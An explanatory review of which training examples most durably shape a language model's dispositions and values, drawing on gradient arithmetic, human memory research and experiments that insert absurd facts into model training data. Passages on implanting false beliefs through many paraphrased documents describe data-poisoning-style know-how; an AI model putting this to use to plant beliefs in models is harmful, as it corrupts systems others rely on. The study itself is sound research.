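# Which training examples most durably shape a language model's dispositions and values

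## The question, the three kinds of example and how persistence is measured

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. It learns everything it can do from examples, starting with web pages, books and computer code, followed by conversations that its developers write or select. After each batch of examples, the training procedure slightly adjusts the network's parameters. The model uses the same parameters for everything it does, so later batches can undo the effects of earlier ones. The effects of some examples survive thousands of further adjustments, while others fade quickly. Knowing which examples last is useful to developers who want a model to stay honest, and to anyone who worries that a few bad examples could make a model harmful.

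Psychologists have a candidate answer for people. Humans carry schemas, learned bodies of expectations about how things of a kind usually go, and they often remember an event that breaks a schema, provided they can make sense of it. A diner may forget a hundred ordinary meals and remember the one where the waiter sat down and ate the soup. The hypothesis is that language models behave alike. (To say that a model "expects" something means only that it gives that thing a high probability.)

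The testable hypothesis is that a schema-violating example, which contradicts the model's expectations but remains understandable, should have a longer-lasting effect than either a congruent example, which fits those expectations, or an incoherent example, which has no recoverable meaning. Either result alone would be unremarkable. Violating examples might outlast congruent ones because models learn more from whatever they predict badly, and they might outlast incoherent ones because models learn more from text that makes sense. Together, the two results would show that persistence peaks between the extremes, and *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models* (Sun, Miller and colleagues, 2024) reported such a peak for false facts. Facts are the easy case, though, and far fewer experiments address dispositions or values. A disposition is a tendency to act in a certain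 way across many situations, including ones not covered in training. A value is a disposition to prefer some outcomes or acts over others and to give reasons accordingly.

### Three examples

Suppose a developer wants an assistant that admits its errors. One training text could show an assistant that is about to be rewarded for finishing a set of accounts when it finds a mistake of its own that nobody has noticed. It reports the mistake and gives up the reward. This example is schema-violating for a model whose training data mostly shows agents taking the rewards they can get. In a congruent example, a user asks for help with an email and the assistant answers politely. The incoherent example is the first text with its words shuffled, as in "reward the nobody accounts its reports of up mistake has".

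Whether a text violates a schema depends on the model being trained. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out the character Anthropic wants its Claude models to have, the company asks that Claude "take ownership of its behavior and mistakes". The story of the accounts may be quite ordinary for a model already trained heavily on that ideal. An experimenter therefore has to check each example against the particular model before training starts. The usual check is surprise, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the text. This check is crude, since a random serial number is very surprising but violates no schema.

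The three texts above are also poorly matched, because the polite email differs from the accounts story in topic and vocabulary as well as in expectedness. A better congruent example would keep the accounts, the mistake and the reward, but have the assistant correct the mistake because the user asked. Sun and colleagues similarly gave the ordinary and scrambled versions of their false facts the same keywords as the absurd version.

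### What a surprising token does to a model

Developers usually train a model in stages. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. Supervised fine-tuning continues with the same objective on a much smaller set of chosen prompts and responses. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) even describes it as no different from pretraining. In reinforcement learning, the model instead writes its own responses, a scoring procedure rewards some of them, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely.

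The hypothesis mostly concerns the first two stages, because in reinforcement learning a model trains on text it wrote itself, which rarely flatly contradicts its predictions. Diao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning*, compared the tokens in fine-tuning data with those in a model's own output. The model either found its own tokens probable or picked them while undecided between many options. The fine-tuning data also contained a cluster of tokens where the model had confidently predicted a different one. The reward in reinforcement learning can still be unexpected, but that is a different kind of surprise.

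In those stages, if the model gives the correct next token a probability p, its loss on that token is −ln p, which is also the surprise. The network computes a raw score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary and then converts the scores into probabilities. The gradient fixes the direction and size of the correction. *Weak-Driven Learning* (2026) gives it as p − 1 on the correct token's logit and, on any other token's logit, that token's own probability. Training moves against the gradient, so the correct token's score rises and the other tokens' scores fall.

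| Probability of the correct token | Loss (surprise) | Size of the gradient on its logit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.105 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.5 |
| 0.001 | 6.9 | 0.999 |
| 0.00001 | 11.5 | 0.99999 |

An unlikely token thus gets a correction about ten times as large as a likely one. As a token becomes even less likely, the loss keeps growing but the correction barely does, because its size can't exceed 1. A mildly absurd sentence and a wildly absurd one therefore produce logit corrections of about the same size at any single step, but the wildly absurd one needs them for more steps.

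This gives a reason to expect the first half of the hypothesis, but it counts against the second, because shuffled words are surprising too. Hardly any of them can be predicted from the one before, so nearly every token in the scrambled accounts story produces a nearly full-size correction. If surprise were the whole explanation, the scrambled version should leave at least as strong a trace as the readable one, so any advantage of violating examples over incoherent ones must have another cause.

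A contradiction and a piece of nonsense can produce corrections of similar size, but only the contradiction pushes hard against one particular thing the model had learned. *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (Sun, Aksitov and colleagues, 2025) includes in its dataset the false statement that a ripe banana is vermilion. Suppose the model gives "vermilion" a probability of 0.001 and "yellow" 0.95 (invented figures). The correction pushes "vermilion" up with a force of 0.999 and "yellow" down with a force of 0.95. If "vermilion" instead appears in the middle of scrambled text, again at 0.001, with the remaining probability spread evenly over a thousand or so other words, the upward push is the same, but no single rival goes down by more than about 0.001. The length of the whole vector of corrections is about 1.4 for the contradiction and about 1.0 for the nonsense.

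Diao and colleagues have evidence that training on such contradictions harms a model's general abilities. They call a token a "confident conflict" when the model gives it low probability and has low entropy, meaning that it has concentrated its probability on a few other tokens. In a pilot experiment, they left out of the loss every token in the bottom 15% for both probability and entropy, and most of the damage that fine-tuning normally does to general abilities disappeared. They then built a gentler method that weights each token by entropy. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model fine-tuned on mathematics in the ordinary way rose from 43.8 to 66.5 on mathematics tests and lost 3.2 points on general ones. With the weighting, it reached 65.5 and lost 1.1. *Entropy-KL Divergence-based Token Masking* (2026) argues instead that tokens at high-entropy positions dominate the updates. The arithmetic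 in the banana example suggests that the two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because either kind of token gets a far larger correction than one the model already predicts with confidence.

This is only suggestive evidence for the hypothesis, because Diao and colleagues measured harm to old abilities. A contradiction might damage much of what a model knew without teaching it anything that lasts.

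### Four measures of persistence

"The example stuck" can mean several things, and experimenters measure at least four of them.

Recall is the narrowest measure of persistence. Researchers give the model the beginning of a training text and check whether it continues correctly. In the 2024 experiment, Sun and colleagues scored the share of keywords the model predicted correctly, along with the perplexity at those keywords, which is e raised to the average surprise. Their 2025 follow-up divided the keyword's probability after training by its probability before. This ratio needs careful interpretation because it favours surprising examples by construction. A keyword that climbs from 0.00001 to 0.5 scores 50,000 and one that climbs from 0.1 to 0.5 scores 5, though the model ends up equally likely to produce either.

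Spread is how far the effect reaches into contexts unlike the example. The 2025 experiment measured it by averaging the same ratio for the same keyword over other prompts on the same theme. After training on a text that linked joy with vermilion, a model gave vermilion as a colour for polluted water. This kind of spread is usually a fault when a model is learning facts, but it is normally the whole aim when the model is learning values. For example, an assistant trained to admit mistakes in accounts should also admit them in other work.

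Then there is resistance to challenge. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, told models that their recent training had included something false and asked them to answer from common sense; they also had a second model argue against the implanted claim for four turns. (Slocum and colleagues combine resistance with spread and with a look at the network's internal representations, and call the result belief depth.)

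Durability, the last of the four, is how much of an effect remains after further training on other data. Measuring it mostly means repeating the other three tests after that training, so a claim that an example was durable is incomplete unless it includes which effect lasted.

These measures can diverge. In the 2025 experiment, Sun and colleagues tracked recall and spread through the first five training steps. The two rose together in Google's PaLM 2, which would be consistent with spread being a by-product of memorization, but they did not in Llama and Gemma. The researchers say they do not understand the mechanism.

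The same recall scores can support different conclusions about which kind of example persists better. Suppose that recall of a schema-violating example falls from 100 just after training to 60 after ten thousand further steps, while recall of a congruent example falls from 60 to 50. The violating example ends with the higher score, but it has kept only 60% of its initial recall, against 83% for the congruent example. A developer who only cares what the model retains at the end should prefer the violating example, while a scientist who wants to know whether violation slows forgetting would conclude that it speeds it up.

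Researchers on human memory have long argued about this. Rivera-Lares, Baddeley and Della Sala (2024), in *Influence of degree of learning on rate of forgetting of tonal sequences*, imagine one group that learns eight items and another that learns four. Each group then forgets two items, which is 25% of what the first group learned and 50% of what the second learned. They count items because, they argue, percentages make the answer depend on the starting level. The review *Measuring forgetting* describes the opposing view, that forgetting rates can be compared only when initial learning is equal. Its proponents draw an analogy with radioactive decay, in which two lumps of the same material decay at the same rate but the bigger lump loses more atoms every hour.

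Pass-or-fail scoring adds a further distortion. Kornell and Bjork (2025), in *Why Empirical Forgetting Curves Deviate from Actual Forgetting Rates*, point out that a person either recalls an item or doesn't, so a recall score counts the memories above some threshold without measuring how far above it they are. They had 99 people learn unrelated word pairs and kept only the pairs each person got right on a first test. Recall was still 91% after 20 intervening trials, then fell to 66% after 80. Next-token accuracy has the same defect. For example, a model might give one keyword a probability of 0.95, and another 0.45 with its nearest rival at 0.40. Both count as correct. If further training cuts each keyword's probability by a fifth, the first falls to 0.76 and still counts as correct, while the second falls to 0.36 and counts as forgotten. Perplexity has no such threshold, which is a good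 reason to report it as well.

### Remembering a text and acquiring a value

In late 2025 a user named Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to recite a long document describing Claude's core values. The document was not in the model's instructions. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, recounts that Amanda Askell of Anthropic confirmed it had been part of the training. The recitation shows that the model could recall a text about values, but doesn't on its own establish that the model acts on them.

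Anthropic's aims for Claude show that having a value involves much more than remembering a training example. In its constitution, Anthropic says it wants Claude's character and values to stay stable from creative writing to technical work, and to hold when users apply pressure through role-play or persistent argument. It also wants Claude to avoid clearly unethical acts because it has internalized good values, not merely because Anthropic approves of avoiding them. For the accounts story, a test of recall would check whether the model can finish the story. A test of the value would put the model in a situation the story never mentions, where disclosing a problem has a downside, and record what the model does and what reasons it gives. For example, the client may have already accepted a translation that contains a mistranslated dosage. A model could pass this second test after forgetting the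 story, or fail it while still able to reproduce the story perfectly.

Results about facts apply to values only by analogy. Sun and colleagues tested factual statements in both experiments, and Slocum and colleagues list normative beliefs among the questions their work leaves open.

### What a fair test has to hold equal

The effect of an example is the difference it makes, so the test needs a comparison model that went through the same training without it. This matters most for congruent examples. A model that was polite before the email example and later trains on many polite answers will stay polite long afterwards, with or without the example.

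Each kind of example also has to be shown equally often. Rivera-Lares and colleagues played 30 short piano clips to students either once or twice. Those who heard the clips twice recognized more of them immediately, and they kept about the same lead an hour and a day later. If an experimenter shows a model the violating example more often than the others, its effect could seem more durable only because it was stronger at the start.

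Variety of wording is harder to equalize. In 2024, Sun and colleagues wrote 200 phrasings of each absurd fact, and Slocum and colleagues found that diverse documents were a key reason implanted claims spread to related contexts. But scrambled text can't be paraphrased. An experimenter can either repeat one scramble 200 times, which removes the variety, or reshuffle the words each time, which produces versions that have only their words in common. A readable example gets 200 different texts that all teach the same thing, which may explain part of any advantage it has over nonsense.

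Strength of initial learning is the most awkward factor to match, because matching it can conflict with giving every example equal repetition. *In Praise of Stubbornness* (Clemente, Ben Houidi and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments that trained GPT-2 and GPT-J models, small and old by current standards, on facts that contradicted earlier training and on facts that were merely new. When all the parameters were updated, the contradicting facts took twice as many passes through the data to learn. When the amount of training was fixed and only a small set of added parameters was updated, the models learned the contradicting facts less well. The comparison was with new facts rather than congruent ones, but the same problem arises here. If every example gets the same number of repetitions, the violating ones may start from a lower level of learning, but if all are trained to the same level,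 the violating ones may have had twice the practice. The best available remedy is to run the experiment both ways and put most trust in a difference that appears in both.

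## What people remember: odd items and events that break a rule

The hypothesis comes from research on human memory, which supports only parts of it. People often remember events that break a pattern, but they also remember events that fit one, and which they remember better depends on how the experimenter tests them.

### The odd item in a list

In 1933 Hedwig von Restorff, a German researcher, had people learn lists of ten items over several days. One list contained ten different kinds of item. The others contained nine numbers and one syllable, or nine syllables and one number. People recalled the lone item more often than they recalled the other nine on average. In a related experiment with pairs of items, they recalled almost 80% of the pairs surrounded by other kinds of material and just over 40% of the pairs surrounded by their own kind. Psychologists now call this the isolation effect.

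People remember an odd item, such as a syllable in a list of numbers, better even when it comes near the start of the list, before they have any pattern to go on. R. Reed Hunt pointed out in 1995 that von Restorff had already reported this, and *Knowledge Is Power* (Greve, Cooper and colleagues, 2018) cites a later experiment that found it again. Surprise can't explain the effect in that position, though it could contribute later in the list, when the reader expects another number and a syllable attracts extra attention.

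The main alternative explanation is distinctiveness, which holds that odd items are easier to retrieve. Someone recalling a list of nine syllables and one number can use "the number" as a cue that fits only one item, whereas "a syllable" fits nine. Consistent with this, people tend to recall the isolated words together, as if they had stored them as a separate category. People also recall bizarre sentences better than common ones when a list mixes the two, but the advantage disappears when every sentence is bizarre. More recent work suggests that odd items benefit during both study and recall, in proportions that vary with the task.

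An item can be odd because it differs from the items around it or because it conflicts with a schema, which is what people know about a kind of thing in general. The word "tomato" in small letters is odd in the first way if the rest of a list of fruits is printed in capitals. A tomato in a handbag is odd in the second way, whatever else is on the list. Von Restorff's lone syllable was odd only in the first way, so her experiment supports the hypothesis less than its fame suggests.

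The kind of test also matters. In free recall, people write down whatever they can remember. In recognition, they see items and say which ones they saw before. In a source memory test, they report the circumstances in which an item appeared. *The Von Restorff Effect in Free Recall, Recognition, and Source Memory* (Kamp, Lenhof and colleagues, 2025) begins with three experiments in which unexpected words had an advantage in free recall, but had one in recognition only when the recall test came first. This difference is roughly what distinctiveness would predict, because a recognition test shows people the item and leaves them little to search for. The source memory results were ambiguous.

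They then ran three more experiments, with more observations of the critical words from each person and tighter control over the order of testing. This time the advantage also appeared in recognition and source memory. The earlier experiments seem to have missed it because a list with one odd word yields only one critical observation, and a small effect is easy to miss with so few. Oddness probably does more than give people a cue for searching memory, since they recognized the odd words better even when the words were in front of them.

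### Two routes into memory

Some psychologists found that people remember oddities well, while others found that people remember best what fits their knowledge. Frederic Bartlett observed the latter in 1932, a year before von Restorff's paper. Marlieke van Kesteren and colleagues later proposed a theory of how both could be true, called "schema-linked interactions between medial prefrontal and medial temporal lobes" (SLIMM). Greve and colleagues illustrate it with sentences about a blue handbag.

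The opening of the sentence activates what the reader knows about handbags. In SLIMM, this knowledge is a schema, a set of representations in the neocortex (the brain's outer layer) that are active together and reinforce one another. The medial prefrontal cortex, behind the middle of the forehead, then registers how well the next detail matches the schema.

If the handbag contains a wallet, it closely matches the reader's schema for handbags. The medial prefrontal cortex then suppresses the medial temporal lobe, which includes the hippocampus, and the neocortex quickly learns the detail that fits. The reader tends to forget details unrelated to the schema, such as the colour of the bag.

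If the handbag contains a tomato, the mismatch produces a prediction error, which triggers the hippocampus and neighbouring regions to store the whole event, including the handbag's blue colour. Storing everything is useful because the reader can't tell yet which detail explains the anomaly. Perhaps blue handbags are a special kind, and a reader who remembers the colour can notice that later.

Finally, the sentence might mention only a bag. A bag can contain almost anything, so a tomato neither fits nor conflicts, and neither route improves memory much. A plot of memory against congruence, from violation through neutral to close fit, is U-shaped, with its lowest point at the neutral events.

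The U also depends on each route working mainly near its own end of the scale. Suppose, using invented figures, that the route for fitting events adds 0 points of memory for a violation, 5 for a neutral event and 10 for a perfect fit, while the prediction-error route adds 10, 5 and 0. Every event then totals 10, so there is no dip. If the first route instead adds 0, 1 and 10 and the second adds 10, 1 and 0, the totals are 10, 2 and 10. So if an experiment finds no dip, one of the routes may not exist, or both may just taper off gradually.

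### A rule taught and then broken

Greve and colleagues tested SLIMM with rules that people learned during the experiment. Participants saw two sets of objects, such as two umbrellas above three shoes, and chose the set with the higher total value. They knew that one kind of object was worth twice as much as the other, and used feedback to work out which. Each pair of objects appeared four times, with different numbers of each object.

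For congruent pairs, the same object was worth more in every display. For violating pairs, one object was worth more in the first three displays, and the values swapped in the fourth and last. For unrelated pairs in the first experiment, the values swapped every time, so there was hardly a rule to learn. People then took a memory test in which they saw displays and said whether those exact numbers of objects had appeared together. Knowing which object was worth more didn't help them answer.

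The table gives the share of old displays that people were sure they had seen, minus the share of new displays they were wrongly sure they had seen. Each experiment had 24 participants, and the differences come from rounded averages.

| Experiment | What was different | Violating | Unrelated | Congruent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rule broke on the fourth display | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| 2 | Rule broke on the third display | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
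| 3 | Rule broke on the fourth; unrelated pairs swapped only once | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| 4 | As in 3, but the number of objects no longer affected the answer | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.11 |

The first and third experiments produced the U-shaped pattern. In the second, the advantage for violations over unrelated displays narrowly missed significance (p = .06). Greve and colleagues suggest that two confirming displays had built a weaker expectation than three, so breaking it caused a smaller prediction error. The evidence is weaker than one would expect from four experiments, because the samples were small and the tests were one-tailed, which means they checked for a difference only in the predicted direction. The advantage for congruent displays in the second experiment (p = .043) would not be significant in a two-tailed test.

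Another possible explanation for the dip, unrelated to memory for neutral events, is that people stopped trying because the values kept swapping, but the third experiment is fairly good evidence against it. In the first experiment, people's choices on the last unrelated display were no better than random key presses. In the third, unrelated pairs swapped only once, after the first display, so they had as many swaps as the violating pairs. People chose correctly on 70% of the final displays, and the dip was still there.

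In the fourth experiment, people now chose the more valuable kind of object and could ignore how many there were, but they were still tested on the numbers. The memory advantage at the congruent end of the U disappeared, while the advantage at the violating end remained. SLIMM predicts this, since only a prediction error should make people store details irrelevant to the rule.

Congruent displays had a different kind of advantage. In the first and third experiments, people remembered the first display of a congruent pair better than the first display of an unrelated pair, although no rule existed yet when they saw it. Greve and colleagues think that each later display that followed the same rule brought the earlier ones back to mind. Later polite examples should similarly keep refreshing the effect of the polite email in the first section.

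People took all these memory tests immediately after each short block of displays, so the tests show which events they stored well but not which memories last.

### When memory simply rises with fit

Van Kesteren's own group had looked for the U-shaped pattern and didn't find it. *Dissociable effects of schema congruency on item recognition and source memory* (Yacoby, Greve and colleagues, 2026) describes the group's experiment, which paired scenes with objects that belonged there (a classroom and chalk), objects that neither belonged nor clashed (a taxi rank and a pen) and objects that clashed (a tennis court and a soup ladle). People remembered the matching pairs best, then the neutral ones, then the clashing ones. Frank and colleagues found the same order with images.

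Defenders of the U reply that people in such studies can use their knowledge to work out the answer. A participant who is shown the chalk can think of places where chalk belongs, such as a classroom, and recognize the classroom as one of the scenes. This doesn't work for a soup ladle paired with a tennis court, because thinking about ladles doesn't bring tennis courts to mind. The strategy therefore raises scores only for congruent pairs, and could hide a real advantage for violations.

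Persaud, Macias and Bonawitz (2025), in *Expectation-[in]congruence differentially impacts recall and recognition of object features*, showed 48 students coloured drawings of 27 objects, then asked them to pick each object's colour from a colour wheel. Some objects, such as bananas, have a usual colour, while others, such as shirts, don't. Students chose a colour in the right category for 94% of objects shown in exactly their usual colour, 85% of those in a slightly unusual shade, 75% of those with no usual colour and 65% of those in a wrong colour. This is nearly the opposite of the pattern on the left side of the U.

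Guessing could produce much of the advantage for objects in their usual colours. A student who has forgotten the banana's colour and guesses yellow will be right if it was yellow and wrong if it was purple. Persaud and colleagues doubt that easier retrieval of the usual colours is the whole explanation, because students scored lower on wrongly coloured objects than on objects with no usual colour, such as shirts. They suggest that the familiar yellow banana interferes with the memory of the purple one. But guessing alone could also produce this gap, since a random guess is sometimes right for a shirt, while guessing yellow is always wrong for a purple banana. When the researchers looked only at answers in the right colour category, the difference in accuracy between wrongly coloured objects and those with no usual colour was no longer significant (p = .06).

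Their second experiment made that kind of guessing useless. Students picked the colour they had seen from four options, and the object's usual colour was always a wrong answer. Scores were 52% for slightly unusual shades, 53% for wrong colours and 49% for objects with no usual colour, which did not differ significantly. The penalty for violations had disappeared, but they gained no advantage. A third experiment tested SLIMM's claim about incidental details by asking about the objects' shapes. Students recognized the shapes of wrongly coloured objects no more easily than those of normally coloured ones (66% against 69%).

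Other experiments that controlled for guessing did find the U-shaped pattern. Quent and colleagues placed objects around a virtual reality kitchen and tested people's memory for the locations. The wrong options were as likely or unlikely as the right one, so people couldn't guess the location from what they knew about kitchens. They remembered very likely and very unlikely locations better than those in between. Ortiz-Tudela and colleagues showed people cartoon strips with expected, neutral or unexpected endings and asked them to recall which kind of ending each strip had. The scores were again roughly U-shaped, though younger participants did better with unexpected endings and older ones with expected endings.

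The guessing objection explains some of the failures, but Persaud and colleagues' second experiment shows that the U can be missing even when guessing doesn't help. They propose that their participants may never have thought of their colour expectations, since they only looked at the pictures and had no reason to predict anything. In Greve and colleagues' task, people had to commit to an answer before learning that the rule had changed.

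### Remembering an object and remembering that it was odd

Yacoby and colleagues compared two kinds of memory for the same events. In four experiments with 138 students, each student viewed 200 scenes that each had an object placed in them, such as a tennis ball or a bear on a tennis court, and rated each object from highly expected to highly surprising. In the recognition test, they picked out the objects they had seen from a set of 400, in which the new objects also belonged in the scenes. In the source test, they said whether each object they had seen had seemed expected or surprising. They could answer "don't know" in either test.

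One group of 32 took the tests straight away and another group of 32 about a day later. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers.

| Rating at study | Recognition, same day | Recognition, next day | Source, same day | Source, next day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly expected | 73 | 55 | 46 | 40 |
| Moderately expected | 69 | 53 | 42 | 32 |
| Moderately surprising | 65 | 49 | 43 | 30 |
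| Highly surprising | 64 | 49 | 57 | 38 |

People recognised expected objects better, and their source memory was U-shaped, meaning it was better for highly expected and highly surprising objects than for those in between. The other two experiments, in which everyone took the tests on the same day, gave much the same pattern, except that recognition in the largest one rose slightly again for highly surprising objects. SLIMM had instead predicted a U shape in recognition and a source memory advantage for surprising objects alone. People also said more often that they truly remembered the expected objects, whereas SLIMM predicts that they will vividly recollect surprising events and merely find expected ones familiar.

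Yacoby and colleagues suggest that people mentally tagged each event as "expected" or "surprising". Events that were clearly one or the other would get a clear tag, and moderate ones a weak tag or none. Recalling the tag would explain good source memory for both very expected and very surprising events, even without a vivid memory of the scene. The study task encouraged this tagging, because participants had just rated every object for surprise.

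The U could also come from the design of the source test. The test reduced four ratings to two answers, so misremembering a moderately surprising object by one step would produce a wrong answer, while the same slip on a highly surprising object would still produce a right one. That alone would make moderate objects look harder to remember. The share of outright wrong answers on the same day fits this explanation, at 24% and 26% for the two moderate ratings and 15% and 17% for the two extremes.

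These experiments come closest to measuring durability when they compare a same-day group with a next-day group, made up of different people, about 30 in each. Recognition faded at about the same rate for highly expected and highly surprising objects. The next-day group scored 75% as high as the same-day group on the expected objects and 77% as high on the surprising ones. Source memory faded more for the surprising objects. Their score fell from 57 to 38, while the score for expected objects fell from 46 to 40, so the clear lead of the surprising objects was gone a day later. That difference could be partly chance, but neither result suggests that surprise slows forgetting.

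### Does it help if the event can be explained?

Under this hypothesis, a violation has to make sense. Sentences are a good way to test this, because a word in a sentence can be unexpected but possible, or impossible. Brockmeyer-Koch and Schimke (2026), in *Explaining away the impossible*, had German students read sentences that strongly suggested a particular last word. The word "bicycle" might be the expected ending to a sentence about someone who wanted more fresh air, an unexpected but possible ending to one about how a man liked to get to work in the rain, or an impossible ending to one about what a man wrote his thoughts in every evening.

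After each sentence, the students judged whether it was possible. In a later recognition test, they identified 85% of the predictable words, 75% of the unexpected but possible ones and 56% of the impossible ones. The 85% figure isn't comparable with the others because the students had already typed most of the predictable words in an earlier task. The hypothesis would predict the gap between 75% and 56% if making sense means fitting into a situation the reader can imagine.

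But in two earlier studies, participants recognized the impossible words best. Haeuser and Kray used a very similar reading task without the judgment, and Hubbard and Federmeier told people to memorize the sentences. Brockmeyer-Koch and Schimke think the judgment task made the difference. They suggest it led students to expect nonsense, so they could spot an impossible word, press the button and move on. With a possible word, students had to revise their picture of what was happening, and they did read those words more slowly. Reading time alone doesn't explain the better memory, though, since within each type of sentence slower reading never went with better recognition.

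The mix of sentences may have mattered as well. Of the 105 sentences each student read, 45 had impossible endings and only 15 had unexpected but possible ones. The possible surprises were therefore the odd items in the list, and an ordinary isolation effect would make them easier to remember. Brockmeyer-Koch and Schimke acknowledge this problem but doubt that it explains the whole difference. An experiment with equal numbers of each type, run with and without the judgment, would resolve much of the uncertainty about the cause.

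Hubbard and Federmeier also tested recall. People recalled whole sentences best when the endings were predictable, and next best when the endings were unexpected but possible. Impossible endings led to the best recall only for fragments and single words. An impossible word can attract attention and stay in memory while the reader forgets what the sentence said about it, which is a reason for caution about keyword scores like those of Sun and colleagues.

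Readers could understand all of these sentences, so none was incoherent in the sense the hypothesis uses. Writing one's thoughts in a bicycle sounds absurd because a reader knows what it would mean. The experiments therefore compare violations that are easy to explain with violations that are hard to explain. A classic study by Bransford and Johnson is more relevant to text that people can't understand at all. They gave people a passage so vague that it was hard to tell what it described. People who learned the topic beforehand remembered more of the details than people who didn't. Since both groups read the same words, the difference came from being able to make sense of them. But the passage didn't break any expectation, so the study supports only the idea that comprehension helps memory.

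### How the U and the peak fit together

SLIMM's U for human memory has a different shape from the peak that Sun and colleagues reported for false facts. The U is lowest at neutral events, in the middle of the scale, whereas the hypothesis about language models puts a high point in the middle, between congruent and incoherent examples. The two are compatible only if incoherence is a further condition, beyond violation.

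| Condition | Example | SLIMM's prediction | The hypothesis about models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congruent | A wallet in a handbag | Good memory | Weaker than a violation |
| Neutral | A tomato in a bag | Poor memory | No prediction |
| Violating | A tomato in a handbag | Good memory | Strongest effect |
| Incoherent | The handbag sentence with its words shuffled | No prediction | Weak effect |

From the top of the table to the bottom, memory would be high, low, high and then low again. There is a good argument that incoherence is different from a very strong violation. If they were the same, SLIMM would predict the best memory of all for shuffled words. But a prediction error requires a prediction, and Greve and colleagues note that a new item in a completely new setting can be as novel as possible without contradicting anything, because the setting gives no schema to predict from. Shuffled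 words likewise don't describe a situation that a reader could have expectations about.

This argument doesn't apply to language models, because shuffled words still produce nearly full-size corrections in training. If models retain nonsense poorly, the reason must be different from SLIMM's explanation for people.

Experimenters can also mistake neutral examples for expected ones. A statement that an unfamiliar town has two bakeries is ordinary, but it doesn't fit any particular expectation. If an experiment's "ordinary" examples are like this, SLIMM already predicts that violations will be remembered better. It is harder to show that violations are remembered better than examples that fit what the learner expects.

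SLIMM makes no such claim in general, and Greve and colleagues' results offer it limited support. Violating displays scored 0.32 against 0.30 for congruent ones in their first experiment, 0.26 against 0.30 in the second and 0.39 against 0.32 in the third. The lead was large only in the fourth, at 0.26 against 0.11, where the test was about a detail with no bearing on the rule. If the accounts story from the first section worked the same way, a learner would remember the client's name or the sum of money especially well, which would be a poor result for a developer who wanted it to pick up the honesty.

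### Remembering the exception and keeping the rule

Greve and colleagues also asked people, at the end of each block, which object was worth more in displays they hadn't seen before. In the first experiment, people who had just seen a rule broken still answered by it 73% of the time, compared with 85% for rules that had never been broken. In the third and fourth experiments, they followed the old rule 65% of the time after a break, compared with 84% and 85% without one. One exception made people less likely to follow the rule, but most answers still did. This was reasonable, since three displays had supported the rule and one had contradicted it. In these same experiments, people remembered the display that broke the rule especially well.

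*Not All Exceptions Are the Same* reports an even wider gap between remembering exceptions and sorting them correctly. Students learned to sort cartoon faces into two groups by their side whiskers. A few faces had the whiskers of one group but belonged to the other. In a test that paired old faces with new combinations of the same features, students picked the old face an average of 63% of the time for exceptions and 47% for faces that followed the rule (guessing would give 50%). When they sorted the faces again, they put 82% of the rule-following faces in the right group but only 49% of the exceptions, which is no better than chance.

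The instruction to memorize the exceptions doesn't by itself explain why students remembered them well. In another experiment, students received the same instruction but recognized 53% of both the exceptions and the ordinary faces. Each exception in that experiment differed from every other face in all its features, so students could sort it by any single feature and didn't need to remember the whole combination. Students remembered exceptions better than ordinary faces only when they had to hold several features together to get the answer right.

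Experiments on how people remember other people are closer to the question of values, because they concern what someone's behaviour implies about a group. Persaud and colleagues describe one by Sherman and Frost, in which participants read about people who acted for or against a stereotype. Participants were better at recognizing that a priest had shoved his way to a good seat than that a priest had given a stranger a quarter. But free recall tends to favour behaviour that fits the stereotype, probably because the stereotype serves as a cue, so someone recalling what a priest did starts from what priests usually do. The opposite usually happens with an odd word in a list. Its advantage appears most easily in free recall, where people can look for the odd one out.

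Contradicting people can change what they say about a single fact. People who give a wrong answer confidently and then learn the right one are more likely to remember the correction than people who were unsure, which psychologists call the hypercorrection effect. Accepting the right answer to a factual question means giving up the wrong one, but people can keep a generalization about priests or lawyers despite any number of exceptions. A value is more like a generalization than a single fact, since it has to guide behaviour across many cases.

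In the 1990s, Ziva Kunda and Kathryn Oleson studied how such generalizations survive. In some experiments, people read about an introverted lawyer, who contradicted the stereotype that lawyers are outgoing. Those who learned nothing else about the lawyer changed their view of lawyers somewhat, but those who also learned a seemingly irrelevant fact, such as the size of the lawyer's firm, used it to explain the exception away and kept their view. In later experiments, moderate exceptions changed people's views more than extreme ones, which sometimes strengthened the stereotype. Being able to explain an exception may therefore help people remember it but also give them a reason not to generalize from it.

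## The false-facts experiment: absurd, ordinary and scrambled text compared

The most direct test of the hypothesis in a language model is a 2024 experiment by Sun and colleagues at Google DeepMind. They inserted absurd facts into a model's training data, then measured how well the model could still recall them thousands of steps after the insertions stopped. They did the same with ordinary and scrambled texts built around the same keywords. The model retained the absurd facts longest, which is consistent with the hypothesis. But the experiment was small, and the texts differed in more than absurdity.

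### One fact in three versions

The researchers wrote five absurd facts, each two sentences long. In one, clouds are sheep that graze in the sky, and in another, laughter is a weapon against psychic imps. Each fact has four or five keywords, 24 in all, that clash with the words around them. The table condenses the three versions of a fact about mammals, whose keywords are "Uranus", "79", "toilet", "epistemic" and "colonists".

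| Version | Content |
|---|---|
| Absurd | Mammals come from Uranus. They reached Earth 79 million years ago on the space toilet that killed the dinosaurs, and became "the new epistemic colonists". |
| Ordinary | Mammals come from Earth, which is "epistemically smaller than Uranus". They arose more than 79 million years ago. A spaceship to Uranus has only one toilet, which is a nuisance for colonists. |
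| Scrambled | The opening of the absurd version, up to "mammals originate from the planet", followed by jumbled words such as "came 79 toilet killed epistemic dinosaurs new colonists riding". |

Sun and colleagues wanted the model to learn from repeated meaning rather than repeated text, because exact repeats are easy to find and delete from a training set. They asked the chatbot Gemini Advanced for 20 rewordings of each sentence and paired versions of the first sentence with versions of the second. This allowed up to 400 pairs, and every fact had at least 200 wordings, though no sentence had more than about 20. They describe this procedure only for the absurd facts. If the ordinary and scrambled texts had less variety, that alone could have made them easier to forget.

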